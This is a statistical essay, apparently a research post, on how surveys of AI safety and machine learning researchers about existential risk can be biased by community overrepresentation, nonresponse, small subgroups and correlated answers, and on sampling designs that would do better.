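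Evidence about recruitment is indirect. ERA, the organisation behind the Cambridge fellowship that supplied most of the safety researchers in Field's survey, reviewed how applicants had heard about an earlier fellowship on existential risks. The most common answers were personal connections and effective altruist sources, even though staff had tried hard to promote the programme. If other fellowships recruit in the same way, many newcomers enter AI safety through these networks.

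However, hearing about a job through a community doesn't make someone a member of it. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a forum essay, describes a recent effective altruist retreat where most of the other attendees worked on technical AI safety or AI policy. It includes an anecdote from a talk there on donating part of one's income, a founding idea of the movement. The audience responded as a neutral one would, and some asked whether any charities actually work. Counting attendees as members would include these people, though they may not share the movement's beliefs.

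Rationalist membership is just as loosely defined. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) encouraged readers to answer even if they didn't think of themselves as really rationalist. Counting everyone who reads LessWrong would give a much higher share of rationalists than counting only those who accept the label. Some researchers also agree with most effective altruist ideas but avoid the label for reputational reasons.

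The field seems to have been drawing in people from outside rationalist and effective altruist circles. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a review of research projects that AE Studio used to frame its questions, welcomes "whole new types of people". Its examples include philosophers at the Center for AI Safety and the circle around EleutherAI, an open research collective. It does not estimate how many such people there are.

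### Overrepresentation or a fair picture of the field

Critics of these surveys argue that an organiser who posts on the communities' own forums will get too many responses from their members. Company engineers who test models for dangerous behaviour, academics who study robustness and officials who write safety standards may never open LessWrong. The donation to safety charities, the vocabulary in the questions and the habit of forwarding links to friends all favour people already in these communities. The commenter who objected to the Summit on Existential Security's guest list made much the same complaint.

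Defenders reply that the field grew out of these circles, whose members set up many of its early organisations, paid for much of its early research and wrote many of its founding arguments when few others took the subject seriously. A random sample of the field in 2020 would have included many rationalists and effective altruists, so reducing their numbers to make the sample look balanced would have biased it.

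Working in AI safety can also draw people into rationalist and effective altruist circles. A machine learning researcher who takes a job at a safety organisation may start reading LessWrong because colleagues publish there, and go to effective altruist events because friends from work do. The share of safety researchers in these circles would then be high even if the field recruited from everywhere. If so, the forum is a sensible place to look for safety researchers.

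Much of this disagreement comes from who counts as an AI safety researcher. If the term means people who work on keeping control of future superintelligent systems, a large share probably belong to rationalist or effective altruist communities, and a forum sample may be close to representative. If it includes the researchers behind thousands of conference papers on robustness and security, the share must be much lower, and the same 125 answers would greatly overrepresent those communities.

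The historical defence also gets weaker as the field grows. Suppose members of these circles made up 80% of the 400 people McAleese counted for 2022, but only 40% of the 700 added by 2025. If nobody had left, their share would have fallen to 55% (600 of 1,100). An open call that kept drawing 80% members would have matched the field in 2022 but overstated their share by 25 points in 2025. If members' average estimate of existential risk were 20 points higher than everyone else's, this would raise the survey's average by about five points. The shares are invented, but the field grew enough between 2022 and 2025 for a change this large to be possible.

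*Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a forum essay from inside the effective altruist community, favors AI safety growing within the machine learning community and effective altruism growing in other causes, though with a good deal of uncertainty. To the extent that this happens, surveys on rationalist and effective altruist forums will describe a shrinking part of the field.

Surveys from the past few years seem more likely than not to overrepresent rationalist and effective altruist circles, because researchers who read these communities' forums every day are more likely to see a survey posted there. This can be true even if the communities are important to the field. The size of the resulting bias is much less certain, and it may be negligible on some questions.

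The communities can also influence a survey's questions, even if none of their members are in the sample. Scientific American reports that some researchers suspected AI Impacts of framing its questions under the influence of effective altruism, because the group had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of the movement. Grace, its lead researcher, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. CaML asked about animals and s-risks because they are central to its work. AE Studio, which wants more research on neglected approaches, asked whether current research covers the plausible approaches.

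### Data that would decide it

An open call can supply two of the three numbers needed for the test. If the form asks about membership, the answers give the members' share of the sample and the difference in views between members and others. AE Studio could have published separate averages for members and others on every question, and readers could then have worked out the result for any share of members in the field they found plausible. In the second invented field, the result must lie between 15%, if nobody in the field is a member, and 35%, if everybody is.

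The third number, the members' share of the field, has to be estimated without using the forums. An organiser could draw names at random from staff lists and lists of safety paper authors, and ask only how often they read LessWrong or the EA Forum, whether they consider themselves members of either community, and when they entered the field. These questions take a minute and aren't about catastrophe, so people who are tired of the subject have less reason to ignore them. Asking about reading and identity separately would also show how much the estimated share depends on the definition of a member.

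Knowing when members joined these communities and when they started safety work would help with the argument about causation. If most joined before they started, the circles have served as a recruiting ground, and surveys that rely on them will miss people who came by other routes. If most joined afterwards, reading the forums would be closer to an ordinary professional habit, though surveys that rely on them could still miss researchers at companies or in countries where the habit never caught on.

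Comparing the views of members and non-members of these circles is easier than counting members, and it should come first. If the two groups on a neutral list differed by less than five percentage points in their average estimate of existential risk, then even a sample that overstated the share of members by 30 points would raise the overall average by no more than 1.5 points. If they differed by 20 or 30 points, the share of members would be worth estimating.

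## Low response rates and the people who do not answer

An organiser who posts a link on a forum can't count the people who ignored it. One who writes to a list of names can, and for surveys of AI safety researchers the count usually includes about half the list or more. How much their silence matters depends on how many of them there are and how differently they think:

bias = share who did not answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

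In the invented field, 190 of the 300 people invited (63%) did not answer. Respondents averaged 29% and nonrespondents 22.7%. The bias is the share who did not answer times the gap between the two averages, which here was 0.63 × 6.3, or 4 points. This formula holds for any average, including the percentage who say "yes", which is an average of ones and zeros, but it doesn't hold for medians.

A survey's organiser never learns what the non-respondents think, but can calculate what they would have to think for a suspected bias to be real. In the 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, 38% of the list answered, and their mean answer to the second question was about 40%. If the whole list would have averaged 23%, the mean from the 2020 survey, then 0.38 × 40 + 0.62 × the non-respondents' average must equal 23, which puts the non-respondents' average at about 13%.

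A difference that large seems unlikely across some 73 people, since even the OpenAI respondents, the least worried of the declared affiliations, averaged 21%. A smaller difference is more plausible. If the non-respondents would have averaged 30%, the average for everyone on the list would have been about 34%, and non-response raised the survey's average by six points.

The 2020 survey also had 60 non-respondents. If the non-respondents to each survey would have averaged 20%, the averages for everyone on the two lists would have been about 28% and 22%, and the gap between the surveys would shrink from 17 points to six. Part of the difference between two surveys can therefore come from different response rates, even if the non-respondents were equally worried in both.

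### The widest possible range

For a yes/no question, an organiser can work out the range of possible results without assuming anything about how the people who did not respond would have answered. Rob Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of one group of safety researchers in the 2021 survey would put the risk above 10%, and 11 of the 19 who answered (58%) did. If the survey's overall response rate of 38% held for this group, about 50 people received the survey and about 31 did not answer. The true share would then be between 22% (11 of 50), if all 31 would have said no, and 84% (42 of 50), if all 31 would have said yes.

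Bensinger's 80% lies inside that range, so the answers alone can't rule it out. But for it to be right, 29 of the 31 people who did not answer would have had to agree with him.

In 2023, 58% of the machine learning researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. Since 15% of those invited responded, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the others would have given that answer, to 94%, if all of them would have. The width of this range always equals the share who did not answer, here 85 points. Narrowing it requires assumptions about why some people answered and others did not.

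### When worry makes people answer

Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 people, 250 of whom are worried about an AI catastrophe, and the worried people are twice as likely to answer as the rest.

| Who answers | Worried people | Others | Response rate | Worried share of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the worried, 10% of the others | 50 | 75 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 80% of the worried, 40% of the others | 200 | 300 | 50% | 40% |

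In both rows, 25% of researchers are worried but the survey shows 40%, even though the second survey collected four times as many answers. The higher response rate left fewer people silent, but this was exactly offset because those people differed more from the respondents. Only 10% of them were worried, compared with 23% of the silent group in the first row.

A reminder or payment that had more effect on unworried people than on worried people would have helped. If it had raised the unworried people's response rate from 10% to 20% and left the worried people's rate at 20%, 50 worried people and 150 others would have responded, giving the correct figure of 25% worried.

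The bias can also run the other way, because worried people may be tired of surveys or too busy to answer them. If they were half as likely to answer as everyone else, a true share of 25% would appear as 14%.

### Payments, reminders and a look at the silent

The best evidence on whether worry affects response comes from surveys of machine learning researchers in general, because an organiser with a list of published authors can learn something about those who didn't reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had response rates of 17% and 15%. To give people a reason to answer that had nothing to do with their opinion of AI, the team offered 50 dollars to one pilot group of about 1,000 researchers in 2023 and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the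 team offered the payment to everyone. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes.

It also sent at least four reminders. AI Impacts reports that in 2022, 8 or 9% of recipients answered at first, and about 17% had answered after several reminders.

Grace and her colleagues then took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 list and looked them up in public sources. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the list as a whole, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The paper's abstract describes most groups as responding at similar rates, which understates the gap for people in industry.

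These differences seem to have had little effect on the results for extinction risk. Respondents from industry and academia gave the same median, 5%. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about one in ten of both groups. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, so having too few researchers from Asia would, if anything, lower the overall result.

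But a comparison like this covers only information available online. It can't detect whether, among young academics in the same country, those who find extinction plausible were twice as likely to reply as those who find it silly. To investigate this, the team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal". AI Impacts points out that respondents who had thought about it little or very little still gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar loss of human power. Interest in the subject probably wasn't what led these respondents to take a 15-minute survey.

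This is the strongest evidence that keen participants did not produce the 5% median, but it is weaker support for other figures. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, so having too many of them in the sample would raise the mean and the share of high estimates. The size of that difference is also unclear, because two tables in Grace and colleagues conflict if they describe the same group. In one, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, which puts their median above 10%. In the other, the median for people who had thought more is 5%.

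Another 492 people opened the 2023 questionnaire and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them left because the idea seemed absurd, counting them as answers below 5% would cut the share who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. That assumption is extreme, and most of them probably left for ordinary reasons.

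Some researchers deliberately decline to answer. For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent what they thought such research leads to, such as campaigns to slow AI or less attention for present-day problems. Grace, who leads the surveys, thinks such people might make up at most about 10% of non-respondents. If that 10% would have given a mean answer of 2% in 2023, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, whose mean was 16.2%, the published mean was about 1.2 percentage points too high (0.85 × 0.10 × 14.2).

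### From 17% to 4%

AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. The paper gives the number of respondents but no response rate. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, or 10%. The team then removed 472 people it had invited by mistake.

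The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The falling response rate could account for some of the increase. If respondents' estimates averaged 20 points higher than non-respondents' in both years, a rise in non-response from 85% to 90% would add one point to the mean, about half the increase.

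The median is more fragile. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%. Another 15 to 45 low answers, depending on how the 51% was rounded, would have put the median below 10%, and nearly 18,000 people on the list had not replied. A headline saying that the typical researcher's estimate has doubled therefore depends on very few answers, although the modest rise in the mean suggests that estimates did go up a little.

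In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London ran a larger survey and made less effort to persuade people to answer. They drew 99,516 names at random from about 165,000 AI preprint authors, sent an invitation and two reminders, and paid nothing. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%. AI Impacts, which counts differently, puts it at 4%.

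| Who counts as having answered | AI Impacts, 2023 (20,066 addresses) | UCL, 2024 (99,516 addresses) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 (14%) | Not reported |
| Finished | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Finished, consented and entered the analysis | Not comparable | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts' published response rate of 15% excludes 1,607 addresses where the email bounced. If both surveys count finished questionnaires as a share of all addresses, AI Impacts' rate is about two and a half times the other survey's, rather than the nearly four times that 15% and 4% suggest. Its payments and extra reminders are the obvious explanation for the higher rate, though the lists and questions also differed.

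Vael Gates, who interviewed AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, got a response rate under 5%. An interview takes much more time than a questionnaire and is harder to take part in for someone who doesn't care about the topic.

The UCL team (O'Donovan and colleagues) and AI Impacts reached conclusions that sound opposed. When the UCL team asked what one thing most worried people about AI, only 3% named existential risk. It would be a mistake to attribute this to who answered, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which more than half of AI Impacts' respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two groups also criticize each other's methods, and both criticisms can be fair. The UCL team objects mainly to the way AI Impacts asked for probabilities, while AI Impacts objects that the UCL team doesn't appear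 to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias.

### Is 15% too low?

Critics sometimes trust a survey only if 60 or 70% of the people invited respond. Among surveys of AI safety researchers with a known number of invitations, none reaches 60%, and the machine learning surveys are far below that.

The reasoning behind such a threshold is sound but limited. A high response rate limits how large the bias can be. If respondents and non-respondents differ by 20 points, a survey with a 70% response rate is off by six points and one with a 15% response rate is off by 17. If we assume nothing about how non-respondents would have answered a yes/no question, the range of possible results is 30 points wide at a 70% response rate and 85 points wide at 15%.

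AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal. It cites Hamilton (2003), which found a median of 26% across 199 surveys, and on the basis of that analysis it expected about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. This answers a charge of carelessness, but a survey with a typical response rate may still be biased.

*The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) combined 59 studies that had some information about nonrespondents, for example from administrative records. It found that a survey's response rate by itself predicted its bias poorly. Bias varied a great deal between questions in the same survey, even with the same nonrespondents. It depends on whether people's reasons for responding are related to what the question measures. For example, if people respond to a health survey because they have free time, the results may be accurate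 about smoking but misleading about employment.

A safety researcher's estimate of existential risk may well be related to their willingness to answer a survey about it. Their years of experience or their opinion of a particular research method probably has a weaker connection. The same 38% response rate could therefore be harmless for one question and a serious problem for another. Rejecting every survey with a response rate under 60% would throw out useful results and favour organisers who invite only people they expect to reply.

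Surveys with different senders and response rates can provide a rough check on each other. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports on a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that 524 of 2,652 people answered (20%). Of those who answered, 68% thought AI safety should have a higher priority. AI Impacts asked a similar question and got 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Chance differences in who replied evidently didn't matter much. But if researchers who care about safety were more likely to answer all three surveys, the figures could all be too high and still agree.

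### Hiding the topic

AI Impacts described its 2023 survey to the people it invited as being about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. People who don't know that a survey will ask about extinction can't use that to decide whether to take it. The emails did name some of the organisers and link to earlier surveys, which could have hinted at the topic. In 2022 AI Impacts had varied the names and logos on its invitations, using Oxford, MIRI, its own name or nothing. Every combination of logos drew an 8 or 9% response, with no systematic difference between affiliations. Grace cautions that she was trying to raise the response rate, not running a careful experiment.

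Advertising the topic may draw a very different crowd. Attendees who answered the questions at the 2026 Harvard event on AI extinction had a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among AI Impacts' 2023 respondents. Kestin and Soares think self-selection probably explains part of the gap, along with two years of AI progress and differences in the wording and answer options. Nobody can tell how much each factor contributed to the 34-point gap.

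Organisers who write to safety researchers have much less room to hide the subject of a survey. The condition for taking part often reveals it. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wanted people who had formed their own views on existential risk from AI, and they could not ask for such people without naming the topic. A gatekeeper at a company will also want to know what the survey is about before passing it on, and colleagues will talk about it. One message from an early respondent in the OpenAI chat channel that carried the 2021 survey could have told everyone there what the questions were.

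Safety researchers are also likely to know the sender. AI Impacts could assume that most of its 20,000 recipients had never heard of it, but it says that people in the safety community often know about its survey and are enthusiastic about it. A few have even written to make sure that like-minded colleagues were invited. If a survey went only to safety researchers, a vague subject line from a familiar sender would do little to hide the topic.

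An organiser might still be able to conceal the question that matters, the one about existential risk. They could invite people to a survey about working in AI safety, covering pay, supervision, publishing and research tools, and put that question near the end. People would then decide whether to take part according to how they feel about their jobs. Someone who is sick of being asked for their p(doom) would start the survey and might answer the question when they reached it. If they skipped it, the organiser could still compare their other answers with other people's. This would probably work only once in a field of about 1,100 full-time posts, and some respondents would resent being led to the question without warning.

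Paying respondents doesn't depend on secrecy, and the field is small enough to make it affordable. Offering 50 dollars to 1,100 people would cost at most 55,000 dollars, while AI Impacts paid something like 100,000 dollars in 2023. Cash would also appeal to people outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities, unlike AE Studio's donations to AI safety charities. It might do little to persuade well-paid company staff, who were the group most likely to ignore AI Impacts' offer and are also the hardest to reach in safety surveys.

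## Small samples and very small subgroups

If a cash payment made everyone invited to a survey equally likely to answer, whatever they thought about AI, the respondents would be a random sample of the invitation list. Sampling error would then be the only error left in describing that list. With a few dozen respondents that error is large, and it is larger still within subgroups.

### The margin for 44 people

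The usual margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of answers. The multiplier 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to take in the true figure in about 95 of every 100 random draws. The margin is widest when p is 50%. For the 44 answers to the 2021 survey it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 44), or about 15 points either way.

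This formula treats the population as unlimited. The 2021 survey went to about 117 people, so its organiser heard from more than a third of them, and only the other 73 could have changed the result. OpenStax's *Finite Population Correction Factor*, a textbook page, gives the adjustment for small populations and recommends it when the size of the population is known and the sample covers more than 5% of it. The organiser multiplies the margin by

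√((N − n) / (N − 1))

where N is the size of the population. Here that is √(73 / 116), or 0.79, which cuts the margin from 15 points to 12. For the 75 answers from 135 people in the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, it cuts the margin from 11 points to 8.

The 12-point margin applies only to the people on the list, who came from seven invited groups, and not to AI safety researchers in general. If the 44 respondents had been a random draw from the whole field, which had about 400 full-time posts in 2022, the margin would be 14 points.

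The same formula gives a fairer test of the 2021 organiser's prediction about one group. The organiser predicted that at least 80% of the group would put the risk above 10%, but 58% of those who answered did. With 19 answers from about 50 people, the corrected margin is 18 points, so the true share would probably be between 40% and 76%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

An average also has a margin of error, which depends on how widely the answers vary. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which surveyed guests of the 2026 Summit, published 59 estimates of existential risk. Their average was 34%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 24.2 points, so the margin is 1.96 × 24.2 / √59, or about six points. Nine of the 59 estimates (15%) were 70% or higher. That share has a margin of nine points, so among similar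 people it could be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

### Why a median can jump

A few more respondents can move the median of a small sample a long way, even though people often prefer the median because it limits the effect of extreme answers.

The median of 44 answers lies halfway between the 22nd and 23rd in order. If those are 25% and 35%, the median is 30%. If the 24th is 40% and two late respondents then answer 80%, the median of the 46 answers lies halfway between the 23rd and 24th, at 37.5%. If the average had been 40%, the same two answers would have raised it by less than two points. Two answers of 45% would have moved the median just as far as two of 80%, because the median doesn't depend on how far above the middle they are.

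Respondents also like round numbers, so their answers cluster at 10%, 20% or 50%, with gaps between them. As more people respond, the median can stay at one of these figures and then jump to the next.

Excluding the five 2021 respondents who named MIRI and the 17 who named no employer removes half the sample but lowers the median on the second question only from 30% to 26%. The MIRI respondents mostly gave high answers, but some of the 17 gave low ones, such as 10%, so the effects of removing the two groups partly cancelled out.

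An organiser can put a rough margin on a median by counting places in the ordered list of answers. For 59 answers, the true median would lie between about the 22nd and the 38th answer in 95 of every 100 random draws. The Summit's organisers published only summaries, in which the 15th answer is near 14%, the 30th is 25% and the 45th is near 50%. If the answers in between are evenly spaced, the margin runs from about 19% to about 38%, so the group's true median could be quite different from the reported 25%.

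### Seven safety researchers

Subgroups are smaller still, and organisers don't always give their size. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* has 111 respondents, of whom Severin Field classed 9.3% as AI safety researchers. He recruited most of these researchers from one fellowship. He reports their average agreement with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but doesn't say how many there were.

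The safety researchers' averages strongly suggest that seven of them answered. The averages are 1.86, 4.29, 3.57, 2.57, 1.57, 1.29, 3.71, 2.14 and 4.71, and each is a whole number of sevenths rounded to two decimals, such as 13/7 or 30/7. Seven people who each choose a whole number from 1 to 5 always produce averages of this kind. No other group of fewer than 14 could have an average of 1.86. Fourteen people could, but all nine of their totals would have to be even, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times.

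The career percentages also suggest a very small group of safety researchers. Field's chart gives 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others, and labels the total as 111. But no whole number of people out of 111 makes 66.3%. The four percentages do fit 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, and Field reports that only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey. The industry averages also fit a group of 14. So probably eight safety researchers stated their career and seven of them rated the statements. These counts are inferred from published figures, and Field could confirm or correct them from his data.

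In a group of seven, one person moving one step along the scale shifts the average by 0.14. The next table shows how many such steps would make the safety researchers' average equal to the academics'.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Steps needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 12 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 8 |
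| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 7 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1 |

Three people would have had to switch from strong disagreement to strong agreement to remove the gap on whether risks are overstated, but the gap on whether safety work wastes time disappears if one person changes their answer by one step.

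The statement about AI welfare falls in between. Field describes support for it as similar across groups, although the safety researchers' average is one point higher than the academics'. If the seven vary as much as the whole sample does, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.9. The difference is only just larger than that, so the answers are weak evidence that the groups differ and don't support Field's description.

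An average can also hide disagreement among seven people. The 1.57 means that their answers added up to 11. Three people may have strongly disagreed and four disagreed, or six may have strongly disagreed while one strongly agreed. The published table would look the same in both cases, even though the second group includes an outright dissenter.

Field split his respondents by profession partly to reduce the effect of self-selection. Splitting keeps the roughly 55 academics from dominating the results, but it can't show whether the safety researchers who answered resemble those who didn't, and it leaves fewer people in each comparison. The paper also gives "36" as the number of industry professionals who prefer rapid development of AGI. That group has only 14 people, so the figure must be a percentage, which works out to five people.

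The Summit's results have similar weak points, including the split over an AI takeover between guests who expected AGI by 2032 and the rest. The organisers don't give the size of either group, but the median date was 2033 and a quarter of the guests named 2031 or earlier, so the early group had between about 15 and 29 members. The overall average of −0.14 is a net total of about eight steps towards fewer resources across all 59 guests, and it would have been positive if nine of them had each chosen one step higher.

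The organisers also report a weak tendency for guests with earlier dates to give higher risk estimates (a correlation of −0.25). If the 59 answers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from −0.48 to about zero.

### Colleagues who think alike

These margins assume that each answer is independent of the others. Colleagues often share opinions, because their organisation hires people who agree with its aims or because they discuss the same papers, so the fifth answer from one research group adds less information about the field than the first answer from another.

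Statisticians measure this with the within-group correlation. It is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. For groups of equal size, the number of independent answers that a sample is worth is

n / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

With groups of seven colleagues and a correlation of 0.3 between answers within a group, the effective sample size is the number of answers divided by 1 + 6 × 0.3, or 2.8. Seven colleagues provide as much information as two and a half independent respondents, and 44 answers provide about as much as 16.

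| Correlation within an employer | What 44 answers are worth | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 15 points |
| 0.1 | 28 | 19 points |
| 0.3 | 16 | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 11 | 30 points |

Groups of seven are realistic for the 2021 survey. The 27 respondents who gave an affiliation came in groups of ten, six, five, four and two, so the average respondent belonged to a group of 6.7. The within-group correlation of 0.3 is a guess, because nobody has published an estimate for the field. It can't have been close to zero in this survey, since the five MIRI respondents averaged 80% and the six from OpenAI averaged 21%.

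Whether this loss matters depends on whom the organiser wants to describe. If it is only the 117 people on the list, the 12-point margin is about right, because almost all of the invited groups are represented in the answers and the similarity of colleagues does little harm. For the whole field, the 25-point margin is closer, because the answers come from a handful of employers out of dozens. Even that margin assumes that the organiser picked the employers at random.

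Field's seven safety researchers are an extreme case. If they all came from the same fellowship and the correlation between their answers were 0.3, they would provide about as much information as two or three people from different workplaces.

### When selection outweighs size

So far, answering has had nothing to do with opinion. Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), worked out how much a sample is worth when the two are connected. Give everyone in the population a 1 if they answered and a 0 if they didn't, and calculate the correlation between that number and their opinion. The error in the sample's average is then exactly

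error = correlation × √((N − n) / n) × standard deviation of opinion

In the invented field of 1,000 researchers, who average 20%, suppose that the standard deviation is 20 points, that 125 people volunteer, and that the correlation between answering and opinion is 0.1. The error is 0.1 × √(875 / 125) × 20, or 5.3 points, so the volunteers average 25.3%. A random draw of only 14 people would typically miss by the same amount. The 125 volunteers are therefore worth about 14 random answers. Meng calls this the effective sample size, and for a large population it is close to

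(n / (N − n)) / correlation²

which here gives 0.143 / 0.01, or 14.3.

An organiser who applied the ordinary formula to the 125 answers would publish 25.3% with a corrected margin of 3.3 points, which excludes the true 20%. If the field had 100,000 members and 12,500 volunteered with the same correlation, their answers would still be about as accurate as a random sample of 14, but the published margin would shrink to a third of a point. Meng concludes that more data of this kind makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

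A small difference in response rates can produce a correlation of 0.1 between being worried about an AI catastrophe and answering the survey. If a quarter of the field were worried, that correlation would arise when 18% of the worried people and 11% of the others answered. When worried people are twice as likely to answer, as in the earlier example of non-response bias, the 125 answers in one row and the 500 in the other each give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of eight people would.

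Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election. Using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a survey of voters, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. He could estimate the correlation because officials had counted the votes. The answers alone aren't enough to estimate it, since everyone in a sample has answered, and there is no official count of what AI safety researchers believe.

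In ordinary polls, "effective sample size" may mean something else. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), the usual version, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced, adjusts for the extra variation that uneven weights cause, but not for any selection bias that remains after weighting.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) replies to researchers who had used Meng's method to criticise large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. One of its objections is that the method doesn't account for errors other than sampling bias. This matters for questions about existential risk, where one 2021 respondent would have answered 15% instead of 50% on a narrower reading of the question. Anyone who worked backwards from a survey's total error to a correlation would wrongly attribute errors caused by confusing wording to the choice of respondents. The reply also argues that a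 survey's value depends on its use, and that one of the criticised surveys was worth thousands of answers a week for deciding where to send resources.

The choice of population matters as much here as it did for the margins of error. Suppose the correlation between answering the 2021 survey and opinion was 0.1. Among the 117 people on the list, a random draw would typically produce a correlation of about 0.09 by chance, so selection would reduce accuracy very little, and the 44 answers would be about as informative as a random sample of 40. For a field of 400 with the same correlation, they would be about as informative as a random sample of 12. The correlation across the field could easily be higher than among the people invited, because everyone missing from the list counts as someone who didn't answer.

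## Survey designs that would do better

Someone missing from an organiser's list affects a survey in the same way as someone who ignores the invitation, so a longer list is usually the cheapest improvement. Other methods can estimate how many people are missing, get answers from some of those who didn't reply, or work without a list. These methods all take time or money and have weaknesses in a field as small and closely connected as AI safety.

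### Merging several lists

In the invented field, the organiser's list of staff at well-known safety groups held 600 of the 1,000 researchers. Those 600 averaged 24%, while the whole field averaged 20%. Suppose the organiser adds lists of people who have written safety papers, received grants for safety work, completed training fellowships or attended a few conferences. Together, the five lists have 1,700 entries but only 850 different people. If the 150 researchers still missing average 14%, the merged list averages about 21%, and coverage error falls from four percentage points to about one.

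The organiser has to delete duplicates from the combined lists before drawing names. Otherwise someone on four lists is about four times as likely to receive an invitation as someone on one, and the people on four lists are probably the best connected in the field.

Drawing 300 of the 850 people at random leaves the organiser more time for each than writing to all of them. If a personal message and follow-up take half an hour per person, 300 people need 150 hours of work and 850 need 425. If all 300 replied and the standard deviation of their answers was 20 points, the margin of error would be about two points. The next survey could draw from the other 550.

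*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a merged list for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies predictions. The panel covers AI experts in general, so safety researchers are only part of it. The team took computer scientists from citation rankings and top-rated conference papers, and economists from a publications database and an existing expert panel. It took company staff from the credited contributors to leading AI models and from a business database. For policy experts, it listed 62 think tanks and research groups and randomly selected up to five research staff from each.

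An organiser who copies that last step should weight the answers by group size. Drawing five people from a group of ten gives each person a one in two chance of selection, while drawing five from a group of 100 gives each a one in twenty chance, so each answer from the larger group should count ten times as much.

Most of the work is finding people and matching their names across lists. Murphy and colleagues planned to invite 550 staff of well-funded AI companies but could identify only 370. The business database had no contact details for three of the ten best-funded companies or seven of the next twenty, so the team left those companies out of this part of the list. A merged list of safety researchers would probably have a similar gap among company staff.

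### Estimating the size of the field from two lists

Two lists can also show roughly how many people are on neither. Biologists count fish in a similar way: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose an organiser has a list of 300 authors and another of 250 conference attendees, with 75 people on both. The authors' list contains 75 of the 250 attendees, or 30%. If the attendees are typical of the field in this respect, the authors' list contains about 30% of everybody, and the size of the field is

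300 × 250 / 75 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 475 different people, so about 525 are on neither. The margin of error from chance is about 160 people either way.

This estimate is too low if people on one list are more likely to be on the other. Suppose the field has 2,000 members, of whom 400 are prominent. The authors' list has 180 prominent people and 120 others, and the attendees' list has 150 and 100. By chance, about 67 of the prominent people would be on both lists (180 × 150 / 400), along with about eight of the others (120 × 100 / 1,600). The overlap is again 75, so the organiser would estimate the field at 1,000 people, half its true size.

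If the organiser could separate the prominent people from the rest, perhaps by seniority, they could estimate the size of each group and add the results. That would give the correct total of 2,000, but the estimate of 1,600 for the less prominent group would depend on seven or eight names in common. With five names in common, that estimate would be 2,400, and with ten it would be 1,200.

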